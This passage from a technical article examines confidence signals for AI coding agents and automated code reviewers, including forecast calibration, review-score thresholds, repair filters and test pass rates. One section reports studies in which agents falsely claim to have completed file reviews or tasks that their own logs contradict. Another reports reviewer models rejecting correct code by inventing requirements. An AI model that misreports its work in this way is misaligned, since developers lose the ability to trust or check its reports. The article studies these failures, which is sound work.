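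This is a clear improvement on agents' stated forecasts, whose AUROC in the study by Kaddour and colleagues never exceeded 0.64 for a single estimate. But a ten-turn exercise differs greatly from a 107-line change in four files, and the probe needs access to the model's weights. The best signals for whole attempts therefore come from the tasks and models least like those in a developer's daily work with a commercial agent.

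### Forecasts and completion reports

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a message such as "I fixed the bug and all tests pass." This is a report of what the agent did, though a developer may take it as a confidence signal. The developer can check the claim that the tests were run against the record of the run, whereas a forecast of 80% can be honest and well calibrated even if the patch fails.

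*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as reporting work in the final message that the agent's own record shows it didn't do, whether or not the result is correct. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit comfortably within each model's context window. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

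False reports can be much rarer than bad work. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. The agents they built from scratch averaged only 11 out of 100 on hidden cases. But the coding agents' own records contradicted claims in only 6 of the 42 final reports on these tasks, and in 3 of the 19 reports on improving an existing agent. All nine of those reports claimed that the work was complete. The other reports could be accurate about what the coding agent had built and tested, even where the product failed on hidden cases. One group of coding agents scored at least 90 on their practice cases and 9.9 on the hidden ones, so an agent in that group could truthfully report excellent test results.

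In a separate set of tasks, coding agents added features to existing agents, and the modified agents also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, the modified agent reported outcomes that did not match its own logs. One was supposed to produce five kinds of output for documentation, but it left four of them empty on every hidden case and reported that the job was complete.

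Model developers now track this behavior. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's recent system cards (documents describing a model's pre-release tests) include a score for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. That would be a large improvement, but it may not extend to long jobs. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

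Software can catch some false reports by comparing them with the record of the agent's actions, such as by checking whether the agent opened a file it claims to have read. Asking another model to judge the report works less well. In Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, model judges looking for false claims of success had an AUROC of at most 0.65 on customer-service tasks and 0.54 on tasks in simulated apps. The judges tended to mark reports as true when they ended with confident language. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies and trained on labeled examples reached 0.83 and 0.95.

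Even an honest agent can't report a fault it hasn't noticed. In the chains of requests that Cuadron and Gupta built, agents submitted each request when they believed it was finished, usually because their own tests passed. Between 66% and 84% of the requests were actually complete, depending on the model. Since the agents submitted nearly everything as finished, a developer could learn only the base rate from "done". Telling the agent that outside verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair the work, raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without that message didn't help.

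## Confidence in code review findings

Developers who can't rely on an agent's account of its own work often have a second model review the change. The reviewer writes findings, each describing one problem. Many review tools score the findings and hide the low-scoring ones. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports.

A high confidence score can mean that a finding is real, that it matters, or that the whole change has no serious fault. One of these can be true without the others. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu et al., 2025) describes a case in which ByteDance's review tool flagged the bare number 100 in a Go program. The comment was correct by Go's coding standards, which discourage unexplained numbers, but the developer gave it a thumbs-down. The finding was real but didn't matter to the developer, and it was no evidence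 about whether the program would crash.

### What a clean review is worth

A review with no findings is weak evidence that a change is safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes have a serious bug, and the reviewer flags 60 of those and 45 of the 900 clean changes. A flagged change then has a 57% chance (60 in 105) of having a serious bug. The 895 unflagged changes include 40 with a serious bug that the reviewer missed, so an unflagged change still has a 4.5% chance of having one.

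In general, if a share $b$ of changes have a serious bug, and the reviewer flags a share $h$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then

$$P(\text{bug} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{b(1-h)}{b(1-h) + (1-b)(1-f)} .$$

The table applies this to four reviewers, again with bugs in 10% of changes.

| Reviewer | Buggy changes flagged | Clean changes flagged | Chance of a bug if flagged | Chance of a bug if not flagged |
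|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| No false alarms | 60% | 0% | 100% | 4.3% |
| No false alarms, but fewer bugs found | 30% | 0% | 100% | 7.2% |
| More bugs found, more false alarms | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |

Removing every false alarm means that every flag marks a real bug, but it hardly makes a clean review better evidence that the code has no bugs. If the team does this by raising the threshold for flagging and loses half of the real bugs too, a clean review becomes weaker evidence than before. A team that wants to rely on clean reviews needs high recall, which usually means accepting more false alarms.

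Whether a 4.5% risk is acceptable depends on how much damage a bug would do. Under the earlier cost rule, a ten-minute human review that catches half of all bugs is still worthwhile if a serious bug would waste more than about seven and a half hours.

### Scores in review products

Anthropic's *Code Review* page describes a plugin with more than 438,000 installs. Five agents review a pull request from different angles, such as bugs, project rules and code history. The plugin gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and, by default, posts only those that score 80 or above.

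The scale seems to mix certainty with importance. In a third-party copy of the plugin's README, *code review*, a score of 50 means "real but minor" and 75 means "real and important". If Anthropic's original has the same labels, 50 and 75 differ in how much a finding matters, since both are real. The scale then has no clear place for a finding that is uncertain but would be very important if real. Suppose one finding is certain to save 12 minutes, and another has a 40% chance of preventing a data leak that would waste 600 minutes. The second would save 240 minutes on average, but a reviewer that is only 40% sure would probably score it well below 80, and the developer would never see it.

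A score of 80 also can't be read as an 80% chance that the finding is real. The README copy describes findings at 80 or above as "usually correct", which could mean 55% or 95%, and Anthropic's page for the plugin gives no frequency. A team could measure the frequency by checking a random sample of findings at each score, including the hidden ones, and recording separately whether each was real and whether it mattered.

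Meta's review tool also combines correctness and severity in one score. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model collects possible issues and another scores them from 0 to 10. The scoring model's instructions reserve 0 for incorrect issues, 3 to 7 for minor ones, and 8 to 10 for major bugs and security concerns. A 5 therefore means that an issue is minor, and the scale has no value for an issue that is probably wrong but would be serious if correct.

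*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The reviewing model gives each comment three separate scores from 1 to 7, for whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake, and how severe the problem is. The system discards comments that score 4 or lower on either of the first two questions, then sorts the rest by severity. The cut-offs are rules of thumb, so the scores aren't calibrated, but because they are separate, a team could calibrate the "fake problem" score without agreeing on what counts as severe.

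Anthropic took a different approach in the managed review service it introduced in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the candidates to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The documentation lists three labels for findings: "Important", "Nit", and "Pre-existing" for bugs that were in the code before the change. None of the labels expresses certainty. A developer can expand an "Important" finding to read how the agents verified it, but gets no estimate of how often such findings are right.

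Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision may still be lower than 99%, because engineers may not mark every wrong finding. The service leaves approval of changes to people. When it finds nothing, it reports that it detected no issues. Its entry among the pull request's automated checks is always neutral, even when a review crashes or times out, so it never blocks a merge. The entry's title gives the reason for a failure, but a developer who only looks for comments on the code could mistake a failed review for a clean one.

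OpenAI favors precision over recall in the reviewer that checks every pull request inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) argues that developers will bypass a noisy tool, however good its best findings are. Changing the instructions alone could move the reviewer along this trade-off, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Letting it read the whole repository and run code improved both precision and recall. During training, OpenAI instead favors recall in its automated checks on a model's code, where false alarms matter less because no developer has to read them.

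Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. Neither figure measures precision, because an author may ignore a real problem that isn't worth fixing or change sound code to satisfy a mistaken comment. ByteDance's tool reached a precision of 75%, but developers changed the flagged lines after only 26.7% of the comments they saw on Go code. For human reviewers at the company, the share was 35% to 46%.

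Developers' reactions are also imperfect labels for whether a finding is real. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had also dismissed several comments as wrong, then discovered after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. A team that treats every quick thumbs-down as a false alarm would fit a calibration curve that understates how often the tool is right.

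Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said in the talk that some people were already beginning to. ByteDance's tool encourages this more directly by posting "LGTM" ("looks good to me") after a developer has dealt with its comments, to signal that the code meets the required standard. On ByteDance's own test set, the tool missed 60% of the violations.

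### Reviewers that reject correct code

A reviewing model's verdict can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python functions, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the code met a written requirement. The models couldn't run tests. One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a fix as well.

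The models rejected more code when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct programs rose from 26% to 73% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 36% to 88% on MBPP. It also accepted fewer buggy programs, but it had accepted very few to begin with.

Jin and Chen classified the reasons the models gave in 4,190 of these mistaken rejections. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the text.

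*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also checked the benchmark. The original verification code never ran the MBPP tests, so it passed any function that loaded. The 533 pairs of MBPP programs also covered only 91 distinct requirements, so a single faulty program labeled correct could count against a reviewer several times. The table shows how the rejection rate for supposedly correct programs changed with the models and the labels.

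| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, disputed labels checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models rejected far less correct code even under the original labels, but the settings and the way prompts were delivered also changed, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models. The last two rows also include Java programs. Many of the remaining rejections counted as errors were due to wrong labels. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed the stronger tests. A systematic check of programs that a model had rejected uncovered 39 of these, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of the 39. The final figures may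 be slightly too low because Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs and could have missed defects in accepted ones.

Some of these defects show up only at numeric limits, such as when an integer becomes too large for Java to store. They violate the written requirement, but many developers wouldn't care about them. When the models had to explain and fix, they wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs, or 8.7% if programs with only this kind of defect count as correct. A reviewer's error rate therefore depends on whether a rejection is supposed to mean that the program has any fault or only one that matters.

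When the models correctly rejected buggy code, a judging model found that 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect. Asking for an explanation and a fix barely changed how much buggy code the models accepted (0.8%, compared with 1.0% for a verdict alone). If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the longer request adds about two false alarms and shows the developer where nearly every bug is. That seems worthwhile when a person reads the reviews, but a pipeline that uses only the verdict gets the extra false alarms with almost no benefit.

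Even so, about 35% of the rejections in that example would be of correct code. If 30 of the 100 programs were buggy instead, the share would be 12%. The reviewer is the same in both cases, so a confidence score for its findings would have to change with the base rate of bugs.

A clean review means much more in this study than in the earlier example. If 10% of programs were buggy, a program that the models accepted would have about a 0.1% chance of a defect. But the programs were short functions with planted bugs, and each had a complete written requirement. Lu and colleagues tested Kuaishou's system on changes that had caused real losses at the company, in large C++ projects. The best configuration across five open models, now old, reported 42% of the faults, and more than 90% of its comments were false alarms.

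Letting a reviewer run code doesn't necessarily make it less strict. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review the HumanEval programs with permission to run Python. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18% of those labeled correct. In 168 of the 171 reviews that used commands, it ran only its own rewritten version of the program. Running the rewrite can show that the rewrite works, but not that the original had the reported fault. Choosing a stronger model helped more. Under the richest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labeled correct, while the smaller Haiku rejected 18.6%.

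### Small models as judges

A team can adjust a threshold if it has the probability behind a yes-or-no verdict, not just the verdict itself. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) trained four models with at most 4 billion parameters to judge whether Java functions were correct, using 19,484 programs with known test results. Each judge answers 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and its confidence is the probability of the token it chose.

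Training greatly improved agreement with the test results. The researchers measured this agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best small judge, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, went from 0.35 to 0.57, slightly above the 0.54 of GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger model without this training. A kappa of 0.57 is still moderate. Two of the researchers read a sample of the wrong programs that Qwen had approved and found that it had overlooked an algorithmic error in 60% of them.

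Precision rose with the confidence threshold for the three judges tested this way. When Llama 3.2 3B was at least 90% confident, more than 80% of the programs it called correct passed the tests, and about 90% of those it called incorrect failed. But at that threshold it gave no judgment on 25% of the programs, and the other two judges gave none on 7% and 21%. Confidence is therefore useful for ranking judgments, but Llama was probably overconfident in the programs it approved at this threshold, since its average confidence in them was at least 90%. Most of the judges' confidence values were above 80%, so nearly all the useful thresholds lie in a narrow range.

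These precision figures would not carry over to a typical project, because about 70% of the test programs were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rejected 77% of the incorrect programs and 16% of the correct ones, so about 92% of its rejections were right. If only 10% of programs were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, 35% of its rejections would be right. A team that chose a threshold on the benchmark and used it to flag commits would get far more false alarms than it expected.

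The base rate matters less when the judge only has to choose the best of several programs for the same task. Crupi and colleagues had small models write up to ten programs and used the judges' confidence to pick one. For four of the five small models, this solved more tasks than a single attempt by a much larger model from the same family.

### What filters remove

Review tools often use a second model to filter findings before a developer sees them. Published precision and recall figures let us estimate how many correct and incorrect findings a filter removes. Meta's test set seems to contain about 192 known issues, and ByteDance's contains 767 violations. The first two rows of the table come from Meta.

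| System | Right findings, before and after | Wrong findings, before and after | Final precision | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models trained by Meta | 18 → 2 | 113 → 1 | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 → 22 | 134 → 21 | 51.6% | 11.5% |
| ByteDance's tool | 349 → 305 | 263 → 160 | 65.6% | 39.8% |

Wong and colleagues emphasize the 78.2%, but at that setting the system reported only about three findings in roughly 80 code changes. The filter, which combines the scoring model with hand-written rules, removed nearly all the wrong findings and almost nine in ten of the right ones. The Claude version reported about 40 more findings than this version, half of which were right.

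Meta measured precision and recall against an incomplete list of issues. Three commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposed the issues, and engineers kept those that two engineers agreed on. A real problem outside the list counts as a wrong finding, which makes precision look too low, and a bug that all three models missed doesn't count against recall. The list probably also favors Claude. The issues mostly concern coding practice, such as naming and duplicated code, so the figures give little idea of how many serious bugs either version would find.

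ByteDance's filter is much gentler. It removed 103 wrong findings and 44 right ones, so about 30% of what it removed was right. These counts come from the main results table in Sun and colleagues, whose text gives slightly different figures for the filter's effect, with precision rising from 54.5% to 67.1%. A model rather than a person decided which findings were right. Recall fell by ten percentage points for code defects, from 44% to 34%, but by only three for readability and maintainability, so the filter hid proportionally more of the findings that developers would most want to see.

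Asking the filter to reason before deciding raised recall but lowered precision. In a separate test on 400 examples, a filter that gave its decision first had 77% precision and 69% recall. One that reasoned first had 66% precision and 82% recall, but took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7. ByteDance chose the faster, more precise filter.

In Kuaishou's results, filtering out false alarms often removed serious faults too. The percentages correspond to 45 faults, all of which had caused losses. With Llama 3.1 405B, an extra validation step cut the false alarm rate from 88% to 75%, but it also cut the number of faults reported from 14 to 9. With the 70B version, the number of faults reported fell from 9 to 1. The step lost serious faults in eight of the ten configurations in the main comparison. The other two both used Mistral Large, and in those it reduced false alarms slightly without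 losing any faults.

### How high the threshold should be

The argument for a high threshold is that false alarms make developers ignore the tool. Sun and colleagues report from user studies at ByteDance that developers who face many comments tend to ignore all of them, including any that are correct, and that inaccurate comments early on damage trust. The counterargument is that a high threshold is certain to hide some real faults, to prevent a loss of attention that may not happen.

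Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for weighing the two. Let $p$ be the probability that a finding is right, $S$ the time saved if it is, $V$ the time a developer needs to verify it, and $F$ the further harm of a false alarm, such as lost trust. Posting the finding is worthwhile if

$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F} .$$

Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 5 minutes of lost time. A bug that would waste 80 minutes is then worth reporting if it is at least 18% likely to be real, and a security hole that would waste 600 minutes if it is at least 2.5% likely. For a naming problem that would waste 12 minutes, the minimum is 88%, and a problem that would waste less than 10 minutes isn't worth reporting even if it is certain. A single threshold of 80% for all findings is therefore hard to justify.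 It would be right for the 80-minute bug only if each false alarm did harm equivalent to 270 minutes, on top of the time spent checking it.

ByteDance's filter is easier to defend. If 30% of the findings it removes are right and a real one saves 80 minutes, the filter is worthwhile once a false alarm causes about 20 minutes of further harm. Many of the tool's findings are about readability and would save much less time, which strengthens the case for the filter.

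Filtering reduced the number of correct findings from ByteDance's tool from 349 to 305. Developers would still see more correct findings with the filter if the extra false alarms without it made them ignore more than 13% of comments at random, which could easily happen. Meta's stricter version reported about 2 real issues, compared with 22 for the Claude version, so developers would have to ignore almost 90% of the Claude version's comments before the stricter version showed them more real issues.

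Neither company measured how attention falls as false alarms increase, and ByteDance's record suggests that precision alone doesn't determine whether developers act on comments. For the first ten weeks of an 18-week period, the share of comments on Go code that led developers to change the flagged lines stayed at about 15%, even though precision was improving. It rose to about 20% after the company expanded its set of review rules, and reached 26.7% only after it began removing rules that performed poorly, including some whose findings were usually correct but rarely led to a change. Several things changed at once, so the cause of the increase is uncertain, but developers seem to have cared at least as much about whether a finding mattered as about whether it was right.

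A better policy is to set the confidence threshold by severity, with a low bar for possible data loss or security holes and a high one for style. Anthropic lets teams approximate this with written instructions, such as to report problems in a scripts folder only when they are "near-certain and severe". Lower effort levels in its local review command also return fewer findings with higher confidence. A team could post likely problems as comments and put uncertain but serious ones in a separate list for the human reviewer, where they don't interrupt the author. The team also needs to check a random sample of the hidden findings, just as it does with high-confidence code that would otherwise go unreviewed.

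## Using confidence in debugging and testing

A team that uses a repair agent has to decide whether the agent should attempt a bug, where to look for the fault, whether the patch is worth a developer's time, and whether to test the patch further. A good estimate of the chance of success can change any of these decisions.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano et al., 2026) tested filters for two decisions, whether to attempt a repair and whether to show a patch, on 174 human-reported bugs at Google. Each bug had a known fix and a hidden test that failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. Google's agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, and made 20 attempts at each bug. Only 11.3% of the attempts passed the hidden test, and 47 of the bugs had at least one attempt that passed.

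### Whether to attempt a repair

Before the agent starts, a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug's title and description, a list of the agent's tools, and its limit of 25 steps. It answers "success" or "failure", and the score is the probability it assigns to "success". The agent attempts the bug only if the score is at least 0.5. This check takes one short request because the model doesn't read the code.

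The researchers also wrote five guidelines for the prompt after reading 50 other bugs. One is to check whether the report points to the code that needs to change. Filtering without the guidelines raised the success rate per attempt from 11.3% to 16.8%, and filtering with them raised it to 21.1%.

The agent succeeded in only about a fifth of its attempts at bugs that scored above 0.5, so a score of 0.5 didn't mean a 50% chance of success. Cambronero and colleagues argue that a filter doesn't need strict calibration as long as bugs with higher scores are more likely to get fixed. They are right about filtering, because they chose the cut-off using a separate set of bugs.

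The filter was weak at separating bugs the agent could fix from those it couldn't, though. The paper's rates imply that it let through 38 bugs (a diagram in the paper shows 39). These were 17 of the 47 that the agent could fix within 20 attempts, so 30 fixable bugs were turned away, and 21 of the 127 that it couldn't. As a yes-or-no signal, the filter had an AUROC of about 0.60, in the same range as that of coding agents' own forecasts before they start work.

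A low score may also be due more to a lack of detail in the report than to the bug itself. Reports that passed the filter averaged 1,239 characters and 5.3 code-like names, compared with 772 and 3.0 for the others. A tool could ask the reporter for the missing details instead of dropping the bug, although the study didn't try this.

### Refusing to write new code

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, developed a similar filter for new code, called CodeRefuser. It makes its decision much later than Google's filter does:

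1. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests for the request.
2. The tool runs every program on every test. It discards tests that crash too many programs, and some of those that produce too many different results. These often contain invalid inputs, such as a negative position in the Fibonacci sequence.
3. It groups the programs that give identical results on the remaining tests.
4. It refuses the task if no group contains a large enough share of the programs. Another version refuses if the programs are spread too widely across groups, as measured by entropy.

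CodeRefuser can therefore save a developer from reading bad code, but it doesn't save the computing time needed to write it.

The researchers set the cut-offs using past tasks with trusted tests. In their main experiments, the model should refuse a task if there is more than a 20% chance that three of its programs are all wrong. If each program has an independent chance $p$ of being correct, this means

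$$(1-p)^3 > 0.2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 0.42 .$$

A task can meet this standard even if most of the model's programs for it are wrong. The standard may suit a tool that can check three programs against good tests, but it is too loose for a developer who sees only one program.

The method comes with a statistical guarantee. Let $H(x)$ be the chance that three programs for task $x$ are all wrong, and let $r(x)$ be 1 if the tool refuses the task and 0 if it accepts. Then

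$$P\bigl(E[(1-r(x))\,H(x)] \le 0.2\bigr) \ge 0.9 .$$

The expectation is an average over new tasks, and the 90% refers to the random selection of past tasks. The researchers test many candidate cut-offs and keep only those for which the past tasks give strong evidence that the average risk is below 0.2. The more candidates they test, the stronger the evidence has to be. The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same population as the past ones, which would rarely be true for long in a real project.

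The guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because refused tasks count as zero risk. If the tool refuses 30% of tasks and the average risk among the rest is 0.28, the overall average is 0.196 and the guarantee still holds. The average can also be low when a few tasks have very high risk, if most of the others are easy. A bound on the average therefore doesn't limit the risk of each accepted task, although the paper says elsewhere that the guarantee does.

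In tests with four open models, all now old, 61% to 92% of refusals were justified on HumanEval and 49% to 79% on MBPP. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval, 73% were justified, compared with about 18% if it had refused every task. But judging by its precision and F1 scores, it refused only about 43% of the tasks it should have. When the cut-offs were set on MBPP instead, only 41% of its HumanEval refusals were justified. These figures are rough because the HumanEval test set had only about 66 tasks, but they are a reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that the cut-offs transfer well between datasets.

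### Where to look for the fault

A team that decides to attempt a repair must first find the fault. Gros and Devanbu point out that traditional fault localization methods need a failing test, which newly generated code often lacks. Reported bugs are more likely to come with one.

One source of confidence is agreement between repeated searches for a bug. *FlexFL* (2024) describes how an earlier tool, AutoFL, calculates it. If a search names $n$ methods, each gets a score of $1/n$, and the tool averages the scores over all the searches. For example, if three of five searches name method A alone, one names A and B, and one names C, then A scores $(3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7$. The scores add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but, as with agreement between programs, A can score 1.0 without containing the bug if every search makes the same mistake.

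A tool can check a suspected fault better when it has a failing test, because it can change the code and see whether the test then passes. In *SemLoc* (2026), a model writes conditions that the program's variables should satisfy at particular points, and a tool looks for violations and tries out patches. The tool ranked the faulty line first in 81.4% of programs. Tests confirmed a patch for 68.4% of its top answers, and 93.6% of those answers were correct. These figures imply that only about 55% of the other answers were correct. No cut-off on the model's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the patch check did.

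The confirmed patch was useful mainly as a confidence signal that showed the developer which answers to trust. A model given all the same inputs in a single question found the faulty line in 82.0% of programs, so the extra steps didn't find more faults.

When there is no failing test, a tool can combine two predictions. Klassert proposes using one classifier to flag programs that are probably wrong and another to rank their lines by how likely each is to be faulty. The line classifier always ranks some line first, even in a program with no fault. For example, if 70% of flagged programs are wrong, and the top line is faulty in 60% of those, then the top line is faulty in $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$ of all flagged programs.

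### Whether to show the patch

When Google's agent finishes a patch, the second filter checks it in four steps:

1. The code has to build and pass the existing tests that depend directly on the changed files.
2. The filter rejects the patch if the last test the agent ran ended in failure.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent edited. It then writes a specification of what a correct fix should do, without seeing the patch or the known fix.
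4. In a separate request, the same model reads the report, the patch, the agent's test results and the specification. It answers whether the patch fixes the bug and explains why.

If the answer is no, the patch scores zero. If the answer is yes, the score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the response. The response includes the explanation, so the score partly measures how predictable the explanation's wording is. In the paper's examples, two wrong patches scored 0.63 and 0.60, while a correct one scored 0.65.

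With the written specification, the model accepted 28% of the wrong patches, compared with 64% when it reviewed the agent's whole record without one. Even so, only 30% of the patches it approved were correct, though that was higher than the 19% among all patches that had passed the build and the existing tests.

The score was more useful than the yes-or-no answer. Averaged over bugs, 14% of the patches that passed the build and tests were successful. This rose to 16% for patches with a "yes", 21% for the top quarter of scores, and 29% for the top tenth. But a strict cut-off hides good patches. If the agent produced a single correct patch for a bug, the developer would see it 54% of the time under the yes-or-no rule and only 16% of the time under the top-tenth rule.

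The table shows the results of using both filters together. The last three columns are based on the assumptions that a developer reviews one patch per bug, that each review takes 20 minutes, and that a correct fix saves either 100 or 400 minutes.

| Filter | Bugs left | Success per patch | Correct and wrong patches | Net gain if a fix saves 100 minutes | Net gain if a fix saves 400 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
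| None | 174 | 11% | 20 and 154 | −25 hours | 73 hours |
| Bug filter only | 39 | 21% | 8 and 31 | 1 hour | 42 hours |
| Bug filter and a "yes" | 33 | 29% | 10 and 23 | 5 hours | 53 hours |
| Bug filter and top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 and 16 | 6 hours | 50 hours |
| Bug filter and top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 and 6 | 7 hours | 38 hours |

(Adding the patch filter can increase the number of correct patches because it chooses among 20 attempts per bug. Some attempts produced no patch at all, so the first two rows overstate the reviewing time somewhat.)

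The strictest combination raised success per patch from 0.11 to 0.53, but left 162 of the 174 bugs with no patch. The agent had never fixed 127 of the 174, so most of this loss did no harm. Of the 12 bugs that still had patches, at least seven must have had a correct one for the average to reach 0.53. The filters therefore removed every correct patch for between 35 and 40 of the 47 bugs the agent had fixed.

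Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a fix. In an appendix, Cambronero and colleagues sketch a cost model. If $V$ is the value of fixing the bug, $C$ the cost of leaving it in the code, and $H$ the cost of reviewing a patch, then showing a patch with probability $p$ of being correct is worthwhile when

$$p\,(V + C) > H .$$

With a 20-minute review and a total benefit of 100 minutes, the minimum is 0.20, and the strictest filter in the table does best. With a benefit of 400 minutes, the minimum falls to 0.05, so even the average unfiltered patch is worth reviewing, and showing every patch does better than any filter. This calculation leaves out the trust developers would lose after reviewing 154 wrong patches and the harm from accepting a wrong patch.

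Ranking is enough to pick the 12 most promising patches, but not to decide whether to show 12 or 33. A rule such as "show the top tenth" still works if a new model's scores are all higher, but it shows the same share of patches even in a week when nearly all of them are wrong.

The bug filter improved the results even though the patch filter also reads the bug report. The researchers suspect that including a patch in the input biases the model toward rating the attempt as successful, while a model given only the report rates the report's quality. Studies of agents' forecasts found a similar effect.

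A repair system can also use a patch's score to decide when to stop trying. *EET* (2026) does this with scores from 0 to 100 that the model gives its patches. On SWE-bench Verified, 64% to 93% of patches scored above 90 passed the tests, depending on the agent and model, compared with 9% to 14% of those scored below 40. The paper calls the scores reasonably well calibrated, but a 64% pass rate is too low for scores above 90. The scores still separate good patches from bad ones well, so a team could measure the pass rates for its own agent and use them to set a cut-off.

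### What a passing test adds

If a patch's probability of being correct is too low to accept it and too high to throw it away, a developer can test it further. Let $p$ be the probability before the test, $h$ the share of wrong patches that the tests catch, and $f$ the share of correct patches that they wrongly fail, for instance because a test is flaky. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,(1-f)}{p\,(1-f) + (1-p)(1-h)} .$$

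Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of being correct, and the tests catch 80% of wrong patches but also fail 5% of correct ones. Out of 100 such patches, 57 correct ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so passing raises the chance that a patch is correct to $57/65$, or 88%. If the same model wrote the tests, based on the same misunderstanding of the task, they might catch only 30% of wrong patches. Then 28 wrong patches pass, and passing raises the chance to only $57/85$, or 67%. Under the earlier rule of reviewing any code below 75%, the developer could skip the review after the strong tests but not after the weak ones.

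Measured detection rates can be even lower. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python programs written by five models and had the same models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14%. The next table uses these rates in the formula, keeping $p = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$.

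| Share of wrong patches the tests catch | Chance of being correct after a pass | Chance of being correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 9% |
| 30% | 67% | 20% |
| 25% | 66% | 23% |
| 14% | 62% | 35% |

The last two rows are pessimistic for ordinary code because the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect and left out programs that crashed. But an agent that has already fixed every fault its own tests found may be left with mostly hard ones.

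Google's researchers also tested the patch filter on 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect problems such as memory errors while a program runs. Each report came with a test that reproduces the bug, but when the researchers inspected the patches that passed this test, only half were correct. For data races, where two threads use the same memory at once, the researchers suggest that some patches added locks that fixed the race but held up other work for too long.

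Keeping the patch filter's top tenth raised the rate on these bugs only from 50% to 62%. Reviewing four of the passing patches gave a 74% chance of finding at least one correct fix. The filter did better on 198 null pointer errors, where it raised the rate from 38% to 62%. The reports of these errors contained a record of the crash but often no test.

### Tests that share the code's misunderstanding

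One of the wrong patches that Google's filter approved shows how a check can repeat an error. The bug report asked for different links for results from a test-sequencing tool. To recognize those results, the agent's patch looked for the field `archive_file` instead of `ts_version`. The model that wrote the specification hadn't seen the patch, but it named the same wrong field, so the patch matched the specification perfectly.

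The risk is greater when the model can see the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods involved in real bugs. One method checks whether two pieces of text are equal. The buggy version returns false when it compares "abc" with the same letters stored in another type of object, and a model that read it wrote a test requiring that wrong answer.

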